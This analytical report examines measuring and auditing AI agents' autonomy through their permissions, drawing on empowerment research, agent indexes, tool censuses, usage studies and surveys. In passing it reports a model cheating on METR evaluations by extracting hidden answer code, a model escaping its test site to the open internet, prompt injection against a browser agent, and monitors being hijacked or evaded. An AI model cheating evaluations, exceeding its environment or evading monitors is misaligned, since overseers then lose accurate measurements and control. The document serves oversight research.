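Suppose an agent can order any of eight products, but the warehouse ships either the right product or the next one in the catalogue with equal probability (the last is followed by the first). The entropy of the delivered product, H(S), can still reach 3 bits, but knowing the order leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the delivery, so empowerment is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. That equals four reliable choices, because if the agent orders only every second product, no two different orders can lead to the same delivery.

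Several action sequences can lead to the same state. In the maze Salge and colleagues discuss, an agent can move in four directions or stay still. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but on open floor they lead to only 13 different squares, which gives an empowerment of about 3.7 bits. Adding a tool that duplicates one the agent already has therefore increases its number of tools but not its empowerment.

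If two permissions are independent, their bits add up. An agent that can choose among 8 stock settings and 4 suppliers can reach 32 combinations, or 3 + 2 = 5 bits. When two permissions together open up outcomes that neither allows alone, as a payment card and an internet connection do, the total is higher than the sum of their separate bits.

The measure ignores stakes. An agent that controls ten lamps can reach 1,024 lighting patterns, which is 10 bits, while an agent that can only keep or delete a company's whole database of 1,000 records has 1 bit. If the second agent could delete each record separately, it would have 1,000 bits, although the worst it could do, deleting everything, would be the same. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not actual reward. Empowerment does not measure actual harm either.

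The original definition also counts only differences the agent can perceive. It therefore leaves out an agent's ability to delete backups it never reads, although a safety measure should count that ability.

### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines empowerment over the underlying states of the environment instead of the agent's perceptions. Its "effective empowerment" averages over what the agent actually does instead of taking the maximum, so it depends on the model as well as its access.

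The method converts each observation and action in transcripts of an agent's work into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then learns to pick out the observation that actually came later from others drawn at random, once using only the agent's current observation and once using its action as well. If knowing the action makes the later observation easier to identify, the action had influence, and the difference between the two scores is the estimate of that influence.

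They first tested it on two text games, a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true value. The estimated and true rankings of agents' states were similar, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. Unlike direct counting, the new method still worked when the same state was described in different words.

The tests on realistic software gave mixed results. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model on WebArena, a set of test websites. Empowerment correlated with task performance on three of the four sites, at 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, possibly because the tasks there depended on reasoning about prices. Pooled across the sites, the correlation was only 0.39, and four models are too few for a firm conclusion. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of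 the tasks, the smaller models ranked higher on empowerment because they called tools incorrectly and received a wide variety of error messages.

In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to an administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The mutual information estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 when it typed invalid ones, although the method was given no information that logins were important. True mutual information can't be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to the approximation. A monitor built this way might detect an agent gaining access that no one had thought to list.

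The Qwen model scored high on the test copy of Reddit despite performing badly. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for external ones such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the score as artificially inflated, which is correct if the aim is to measure ability. An auditor would also want to know that the test environment let the model reach the open internet.

Effective empowerment is calculated from transcripts, so, like access logs, it misses permissions that an agent has never used. An unused token for deleting a database, for example, would not raise the agent's score. The maximum in the original definition of empowerment would include the token, but calculating that maximum requires a complete model of what every action leads to, which nobody has for a browser or a command line.

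### Matching the rule to the decision

A combination rule works best for deciding whether an agent may run unsupervised, because it gives a yes or no before anything has gone wrong and shows which permission to remove. The office could let the sourcing agent run unsupervised if it removed any one of three permissions: the agent's hosting account, its budget or its ability to start agents.

The highest single score is more useful for deciding who must sign off on an agent and which backups to test. By that measure, the clean-up agent needs attention first, even though it passes the combination rule. Sums work tolerably for tracking one agent over time on an unchanged scale, where a rise from 5 to 8 means somebody has widened its access, but they are a poor way to compare different agents. Checklists suit buyers who want the same answers from several vendors. Empowerment is still a research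 tool, and for now its most promising use is flagging unusual moments in tests.

All of these methods depend on choices that measurement can't settle. The office's scale treats spending £2,000 a month as equal to editing any stock record. The office could check that against the cost of restoring the database, but the comparison gets harder when the person harmed is a customer whose address leaks. Someone applying Meta's rule has to decide which suppliers are trustworthy and which data is sensitive, and will block useful agents if they read the rule strictly or let the attack through if they read it loosely.

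Zheng and colleagues use ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether a system's risk is acceptable, and advise other organisations to use their own questionnaires. Two firms could therefore follow the same procedure for identical agents with identical permissions and allow them different levels of autonomy.

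## What deployed agents have been allowed to do, 2024 to 2026

Firms seldom publish what they allow their agents to do, so most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have read the documentation of well-known products and counted the tools that developers publish, and Anthropic has analysed its own usage logs. These sources are only loosely comparable, because documentation describes what a product permits, tool counts suggest what developers install, and logs record what agents did.

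### The AI Agent Index

Casper, Bailey and colleagues published the first AI Agent Index in early 2025. It covered 67 systems, of which 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use and 49 came from companies. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered only 30 agents but had 45 fields of information on each. The two editions used different criteria, so the drop from 67 to 30 does not indicate a trend.

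Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where user and agent plan together. It had to make at least three tool calls on its own and handle vague instructions. It also needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its tools, and it had to be a public, general-purpose product with either a large audience or a prominent maker. The Index therefore can't show how common write access is, because it includes only agents that have it.

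Seven researchers filled in the fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and didn't test how the agents behaved. Makers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| Type of product | Agents | Typical actions | Level on Feng and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with tools | 12 | Uses tools during a conversation, then waits for the next message | 1 to 3 |
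| Browser agent | 5 | Clicks, types and navigates on web pages | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise platform | 13 | Updates records, often in customer databases | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed |

On an enterprise platform, a person chooses the triggers, actions and limits, and the agent then runs when an email arrives or a record changes. Six products in the Index work this way with nobody involved in individual tasks. A single chat product can also answer a question at level 1 and then spend a long time on a research task at level 3 or above.

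Approval steps depend on the type of product. Three command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents let the user watch critical actions live. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four others run autonomously without one. Some enterprise platforms offer only a switch that stops every agent at once.

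Only nine of the 30 products document a sandbox or similar isolation, and these are mostly developer tools and browser agents. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe optional guardrails but no containment. Nine products document no guardrails.

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The gaps were concentrated in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) had no public information. If both figures count gaps in the same way, only 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%) were empty. Makers evidently describe what their products do far more readily than how they tested them. Enterprise platforms lacked 66% of the safety entries, browser agents 60% and chat products 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

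A safeguard may exist even if its field is empty. The Index distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed "none", and an enterprise vendor may describe its sandbox only to paying customers. An auditor who relies on public documents would still know little about most of these products.

### A census of published tools

Stein's census covers tools rather than products. Stein searched GitHub for repositories described as MCP servers and added entries from Smithery, a registry of such servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the published descriptions and discarded entries that were not servers or listed no clear tools. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action, the three functions in CAISI's taxonomy.

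Stein also collected monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python software, because a published tool may go unused. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% in the 16 months to February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

General-purpose tools, which work in open environments such as the web, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Servers with tools that can act, such as browser automation, accounted for 94% of general-purpose server downloads. General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers throughout, so the rise came from what people chose to install, not from what developers offered.

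The number of payment servers grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein describes them both as servers that can execute payments and as servers with any payment tools, so some may only display invoices or create payment links. Even if many were misclassified, the increase would still be large.

All the usage figures treat downloads as a proxy for use, but an installed tool may never run. The census also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If 100 people install a server with two tools that read a calendar and eight that change it, the census records 200 perception downloads and 800 action downloads, even if all 100 people only ever read their calendars. The 65% is therefore closer to a measure of the access agents had than of what they did with it.

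Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (20%) have download data. Servers that run remotely don't appear in the registries, and neither do many connectors that users switch on inside a chat product. The sample also leans towards programmers. Software and IT tools account for about 90% of downloads, compared with 80% of recorded uses on Smithery.

The classification relies on developers' descriptions of their tools, and nobody ran the tools to check them. Stein read the descriptions of older servers in October 2025 and those of newer servers in February 2026. If a server began as read-only in early 2025 and gained a delete function that summer, the census counts the delete function from the start. This would make the early share of action tools too high, so the true rise may be larger than Stein reports.

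People with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples by hand to check the model. The table gives how often they agreed with it, along with Fleiss' kappa.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Payment capability | 83% | 0.42 |
| Task domain, for whole servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| Open or constrained environment | 72% | 0.3 |

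The rise in action tools is measured with the most reliable of these labels, and the rise in general-purpose tools with the least reliable. Random labeling errors at a constant rate would make a real rise look smaller but would not create one. Mislabeling one very popular server is a bigger risk, because companies' official servers account for about 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

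### What users let agents do

An agent's installed tools show little about whether anyone supervises it. The most detailed evidence on supervision is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses interactive Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Anthropic can follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it can examine each API call only in isolation.

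The median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers from this that users were giving the agent less freedom than it could already handle, although the user base was also changing quickly.

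Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Approval settings alone would not show these interruptions. Anthropic interprets both changes as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction under any style of supervision.

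Claude judged the context of each sampled tool call. It found at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, on 80% of calls and some human involvement in 73%. It classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would still take eight irreversible actions.

These figures probably overstate how closely people supervised the agents. Hand checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as upper bounds. Claude also inferred the safeguards from the text around each call, where a written instruction can look like an enforced limit. The figures can miss some supervision too, since a customer may review an agent's output in software that Anthropic never sees. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than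 for the simplest ones (87%).

Claude also rated risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A group of calls that autonomously traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. The risk score seems low for payments that no bank can reverse, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Many of the riskiest calls, including attempts to steal credentials, looked like security tests.

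Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, rising to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and falling to about eight when users kept control of the execution. The share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software, the kind of work most likely to involve live systems, grew from 14% to 21%.

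### From manual approval to auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans so that users no longer approve each file edit or shell command, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Instead, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in when the change took effect.

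Anthropic justified the change with data on how people used manual approval. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

According to another 2026 figure from Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 48% of users had effectively let the agent run any command without asking, and if they are shares of those with a rule, about 24% had, which is still high for a product that asked by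 default.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers had less reason to be careful than usual, since they were working on someone else's project in a test environment, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the environment stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't easily explain why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

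Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's advice has also loosened. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature as a research preview, recommended isolated environments. By August, Anthropic was recommending that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

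This change made Claude Code more autonomous on 14 August if an access measure counts only approvals by people. That is true in one sense, because people now make fewer of the decisions. But the earlier setting gave users less control than it appeared to, because they approved 97% of requests. A permission profile should therefore state who or what approves each kind of action and how often the approver refuses.

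### Four products compared

The first three profiles below are based on Staufer and colleagues' reading of the developers' public documentation at the end of 2025. The fourth describes Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans after the August 2026 change.

| Product | What it can act on | What needs a person's approval | What the user can change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | A hosted virtual computer with a browser and a sandboxed terminal, which has limited network access | Sensitive steps such as checkout | Can watch critical actions live |
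| Comet (Perplexity) | Websites, through the user's browser | Nothing once the task has started | Cannot easily intervene until the task ends |
| Breeze agents (HubSpot) | Mainly the firm's own databases and tools | Each action by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval | Can turn approval off when building the agent; no documented way to stop a run |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | The user's files and command line | Nothing routinely, but prompts return after repeated blocks | Can choose another mode, including one that skips checks; administrators can fix the mode or disable auto mode |

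Comet and the Breeze agents can both reach level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but their access is very different. A Breeze agent works mostly inside one company's systems, which Staufer and colleagues call a natural sandbox. This confinement protects outsiders better than the company, since an agent confined to a customer database can still damage that database. Comet can visit any website, and security researchers found in 2025 that text on a malicious page could act as a command to it. With no approval step, such a page could make Comet do anything the user's browser allowed.

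ChatGPT Agent has the clearest limits of the four. OpenAI runs the agent's browser and terminal on a separate computer, so by default a mistaken command doesn't affect the user's own files. The user's accounts are still exposed if the agent logs in to them.

No row fully describes a deployment, because each office adds its own connectors, credentials and spending limits. The rows also go out of date. Anthropic's February study described manual approval as the default in Claude Code, but that description was out of date within six months.

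### What nobody has measured

Together, the studies suggest that agents gained wider access during this period while people approved fewer of their individual actions. The evidence comes mostly from programming. Software work accounts for 90% of the census's downloads and nearly half of Anthropic's sampled tool calls, and Claude Code is a coding tool. Programmers can test code before they release it and usually restore an earlier version. The same settings could be much riskier in an accounts department, and there is little evidence on how often such departments use them.

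Private deployments are the largest gap in the evidence. The Index excludes agents that companies use only internally, and the census counts only published tools. Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' separate tool calls into sessions. Its later study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. That use includes the scheduled and unattended runs that matter most for persistence. If a small firm built the purchasing agent for itself, at most some unconnected tool calls would appear in these studies.

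The closest available evidence on private agents is a survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), which Stein cites. It covered 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed agents, and found that 68% of deployments typically allow at most ten steps before a person intervenes. That suggests much tighter limits than the Claude Code figures do. However, the answers are self-reported, and a limit on steps doesn't measure what an agent can do in a single step.

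None of these studies measures effective access either, meaning what an agent's credentials would let it do. They record tools, settings or actions, so they would have missed the stray token that the agent at PocketOS used. Measuring effective access would require a sample of firms to let researchers inspect their credentials and connected systems, and firms have obvious reasons to refuse.

Counting published tools may also become less informative. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. An agent that can write a tool when it needs one has no reason to publish it, so the tool would not appear in a registry.

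## How a permission profile can be audited

An inspector whom a firm let in could answer many of these questions from records. Whether the purchasing agent's key can delete a stock record depends on the key and the database, so the inspector can look up the key's rights or try it on a dummy record. The model takes no part in the check, so it can't underperform on purpose or behave better because it has noticed the inspection. Two inspectors who try the same key should also get the same answer. This is the strongest argument for using permissions as a proxy for autonomy, and it has become stronger as capability tests have become harder to interpret.

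### Compared with testing the model

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each estimate requires six attempts at every task (about 1,000 runs in all), both automated and manual searches for cheating, and several human reviewers. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

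METR (2026) enlarged the suite it uses to measure time horizons from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder reported a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The model can also interfere with the measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

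| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It also saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and it worries that later models may learn to hide misbehaviour from monitors.

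In November METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Tasks like this extend the range of the test but require someone to judge the answers.

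Comparing permission checks with time horizons makes permission checks look slightly better than they are, because a time horizon describes what a model can do with well-specified work, while a key check describes what one deployment can do to one database. Permission checks also lose their advantage when a model enforces the limit. An auditor can see in Claude Code's settings that its automatic classifier is on, but needs another behavioural test to find out which commands it blocks. A profile should therefore state whether ordinary code or a model's judgement enforces each limit.

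Outside auditors of a permission profile can also get evidence that the audited firm didn't write. A firm that runs a purchasing agent can withhold its settings, but its bank, mail provider and suppliers keep their own records of what the agent did, and an auditor can get copies with the firm's consent. In capability tests, developers control the evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report on METR's later review of Anthropic, says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

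### The audit in order

Suppose an auditor examines the ordering deployment, which reads and answers supplier mail, records deliveries and sends orders under £200 to ten listed suppliers.

The auditor starts by listing the agents, their tools and their credentials. The IT department usually has a list of the agents, the harness's configuration shows the tools, and the office's password store contains most of the credentials. The most likely gap is an undeclared agent, so the auditor should also check card statements for model providers' charges and look for apps that staff have connected to their own accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 68% of survey respondents were highly confident they could see their AI agents and 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year, so at least half were in both groups. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises,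 survey finds* (2026) reports that the survey had 418 responses and that Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities, commissioned it. Firms that search harder also find more unknown agents, so the 82% isn't purely a sign of neglect.

Next the auditor should get the access policies from the administrators of the stock database, the mail system and the suppliers' portals, because the agent's own configuration shows only what access somebody intended it to have. These policies can still mislead if their labels are vague, as happened with the domain token at PocketOS.

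The third step is to compute indirect access. No one already holds the evidence for this, so the auditor has to assemble it from the list of scheduled jobs, the owners of shared folders and the rights of every program that reads what the agent writes. The result is an upper bound on indirect access only through the programs the auditor included. If the agent has a command line, there may be no general way to calculate this bound.

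The auditor then compares the access granted with the access used. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the deployer, the organisation that operates the agent, can see all the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. Each log is incomplete in a different way, so it is useful to compare them. The figures below are invented.

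| Permission | Uses in 90 days, harness log | Uses in 90 days, receiving system's log |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to known suppliers | 212 | 212 |
| Record deliveries | 305 | 305 |
| Send orders under £200 | 118 | 131 |
| Correct year-end stock totals | 0 | 0 |

The office may be able to remove the access in the last row, but a 90-day log can miss a task done only in December. The third row is more urgent because suppliers received 13 orders that the harness never sent. Something else has used the agent's credential, and the harness log alone would not have revealed it.

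This comparison fails if the agent shares an account, because the last column of the table would mix the agent's orders with the buyer's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covers another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 professionals, in which 43% said their agents used shared or generic service accounts and 31% said agents operated under a person's identity. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software identities, paid for the survey.

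In the fifth step the auditor tries actions that should fail: an order for exactly £200, an order to an eleventh supplier, a message to a stranger, the deletion of a stock record, and five £180 orders in a row. The auditor should send these requests directly with the agent's credential rather than ask the agent to make them, because if the model declines, the auditor learns only how it behaved on that occasion, not whether the limit is enforced. For each blocked request, the auditor should also confirm that a permitted one, such as a £20 order, goes through, because a network fault would block both.

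An auditor who tests permissions by attempting actions produces the evidence directly, so nobody can edit it beforehand. But the tests cover only the actions the auditor thought to try, and an attempt that unexpectedly succeeds can do real damage. Using dummy records and a supplier who has agreed to cooperate reduces that risk. A separate test system reduces it further, but its settings may differ from those of the live system.

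Finally, the auditor repeats the checks after every change, such as a new tool, a wider scope, a different approval setting, or a new scheduled job that reads the agent's folder. Software can compare most of these settings daily with those recorded in the last audit. If the office checks only every 90 days and changes happen at random times, a change goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, compared with half a day if it checks daily. A temporary hosting account that lasts 60 minutes can still open and close between daily checks. The office's change records and the vendors' release notes show when to check again, but they omit changes a vendor doesn't announce.

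### What happened with Android

Early versions of Android are a precedent for auditable permissions. They required every app to declare its permissions and showed the user the list before installation. The user could accept the whole list or not install the app. Anyone could read the declarations, which made the system unusually easy to audit.

In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues audited the permissions requested by Android apps. Their program, Stowaway, examined an app's compiled code to work out which system functions it called and which permissions those calls needed, then compared these with the permissions the app had requested. This required neither the developers' cooperation nor any view about their motives. Of the 940 apps they tested, about a third requested more permissions than they needed. The developers seemed to be trying to request the minimum,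 and Felt and colleagues attributed many of the errors to poor documentation.

The users who were supposed to act on the same declarations did much worse. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

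Since Android 6.0 (2015), apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while running, and users can refuse or later withdraw them. Android 11 (2020) added permissions that last for a single use and began withdrawing sensitive permissions from apps that people had stopped using.

Automatic withdrawal looks the most useful of these changes for agents, because it works without anyone's attention. Asking at the moment of use suits an app that needs the camera once, but an agent may ask dozens of times a day, and Claude Code's users approved nearly all such prompts. Stowaway wouldn't work well for agents. It relied on Android's fixed set of system functions and on code that determined what the app could call, whereas an agent with a command line writes new code as it works.

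### How many organisations could pass

In October 2026, 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). At least 35% therefore claimed general visibility without saying they could see and audit every action. Seventy percent also let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

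TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* covers a survey sponsored by Illumio, which sells software that restricts which of a firm's systems can connect to each other and so benefits from the finding that respondents neglect such restrictions. Asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, although an auditor can check those only by testing behaviour. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio attributes the neglect of explicit permissions to the difficulty of deciding what a new agent should be allowed to do, and says firms that plan to tighten its access later rarely do so. His explanation is believable, though it also helps sell Illumio's product.

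Other vendors have found similar gaps. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and the interfaces they use, reports a survey in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) in which 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% gave agents least-privilege access. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) reports that the identity-security firm SailPoint found 52% of companies could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared. Illumio asked about actions and SailPoint about data, so the difference between their figures doesn't show a decline.

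These sponsors all chose the questions, and there is no sign in the published results that anyone checked the answers. Still, respondents have little reason to make their employers look worse than they are, and someone who says "we can audit every action" may be thinking only of actions that pass through one monitored tool. The 49% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### How an accurate profile becomes wrong

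AI agents often keep their access after they no longer need it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a column by a co-founder of the identity-management company JumpCloud, describes how this usually happens. A team lends its pilot agent an existing service account to prove that it works, the pilot goes into production, and the original token stays active. Cequence found that organisations had paused, dropped or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many of which left live credentials behind. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, another seller of access controls, in which 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. The JumpCloud column recommends giving each agent a named owner, setting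 a time limit on each permission, and testing the procedure for revoking access before anyone needs it.

Users can also change the settings the auditor recorded. Delinea found that 76% of employees had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, and some had set up connections themselves. If twelve buyers each run their own copy of the purchasing agent, a profile of the default settings may describe none of the copies. The auditor should record the loosest setting a user can choose and how many users have chosen it. An administrator can remove the problem by locking the setting, but this also stops people who have a good reason to change it.

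A buyer can stop reviewing requests carefully even though the approval setting stays the same. Shavit and colleagues ask whether minimum review times would keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". An auditor could measure the problem by planting requests that the buyer should refuse. Even if the buyer refuses all 20 planted requests, they could still be missing up to about 14% of bad requests, because a buyer with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Buyers who know about the test will also read more carefully than usual. METR has the same problem when it tests models.

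Tools are even harder to keep track of, because somebody else may control them. An MCP server's operator can add a delete function to a calendar tool at any time, and the protocol includes a message for telling connected software that the list of tools has changed. In Cequence's survey, 14% of organisations let agents connect to any MCP server. Among those that used an approved list, 49% had a dedicated team regularly maintaining and auditing it. One remedy is to store a hash of each tool's name, description and parameters at the time of review, and to block the tool if the hash changes. This would catch the new delete function, but not new code behind an unchanged description on a remote server. In that case the office has to rely on the credential. If the calendar service accepts the agent's token only for reading, the altered tool can't use it to delete anything.

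### Logs, identifiers and their costs

Chan and colleagues propose three ways to keep watch on agents between audits. An agent identifier marks an agent's requests or other output to show that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. With an identifier, a supplier could tell the purchasing agent's orders from the buyer's. The identifier can also link to an "agent card", a record of the agent's tools, permissions, goals and responsible people, which is close to a permission profile attached to the agent. Real-time monitoring uses software to flag or stop actions that break clear rules, such as a cap on spending, and doesn't require anyone to store the data. Activity logs support later investigation, and may have to be kept longer than the agent is in use because some harms take months to appear.

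*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to trace than human agents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support standards for agent identifiers.

These measures can be expensive. Shavit and colleagues note that having the same model check all of an agent's output may double the cost of running it. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss what a stronger agent does, and competing vendors will feel pressure to cut costs. An attacker's message that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads the same text. A fixed rule in ordinary code can't be hijacked this way, but in Cequence's survey only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act.

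Privacy is the harder problem. The purchasing agent's log contains suppliers' letters and shows much of what the buyer does in a working day. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of people's activities, information about the agents amounts to information about the people. Some model providers already sell business customers a service that stores no logs. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers in which 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents. No other barrier was named more often. The survey's sponsor, Trellix, sells detection software. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each party the least detail it needs: totals for most purposes, records without names for some, and identifiable records only on a justified request.

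Identifiers can also concentrate power. If banks and shops accept only agents with identifiers from a few trusted companies, users have to choose one of those companies, even if its logging is intrusive. Chan and colleagues propose a free, independent certifier modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that issues certificates for secure websites. Even with such a certifier, sites can refuse agents they recognise, as Amazon did with Perplexity's, so operators have a reason to stay anonymous. An agent can avoid the interfaces that demand an identifier by clicking through a website like a person.

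Someone can also download a model and run it without any deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask large users for proof of monitoring, but a cloud company would not know about a small office running the purchasing agent on its own computer. If that office kept no logs, the auditor would have only the records of the office's bank, mail provider and suppliers.

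## Harm from affordances that look benign

The main objection to measuring autonomy by access is that harm can come from permissions that looked too harmless to worry about, in which case even complete logs and an accurate profile help little. People judge a permission by its purpose, but harm depends on everything a system can do with it, including uses nobody considered. If most serious harm came this way, a low access score could be worse than no score, because firms would remove the alarming permissions, feel safe and stop looking for other risks.

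Access that looks harmless can lead to harm in four ways. Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A tool can have a harmful use that nobody foresaw. Text alone can move people to act. Many agents can do damage together while each stays within its limits.

### Permissions that are harmful only together

Suppose an office has an agent that handles deliveries. It reads the staff holiday calendar to avoid booking deliveries when the building is closed, and it writes notes to couriers. Each permission alone would score near the bottom of any autonomy scale. With both, the agent can tell strangers that the building will be empty for the first two weeks of August and that they may leave parcels by the back door. It could do this without an attacker's involvement, because the note is useful to an honest courier.

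A reviewer who examines permissions one at a time will miss harm that comes from combining them, and there are too many combinations to examine them all. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and over a million groups of two or more. Combination rules reduce the work by naming dangerous groups in advance, but they cover only the dangers that the rule writers thought of. Meta's rule would let the delivery agent run unsupervised as long as it never handles text from strangers.

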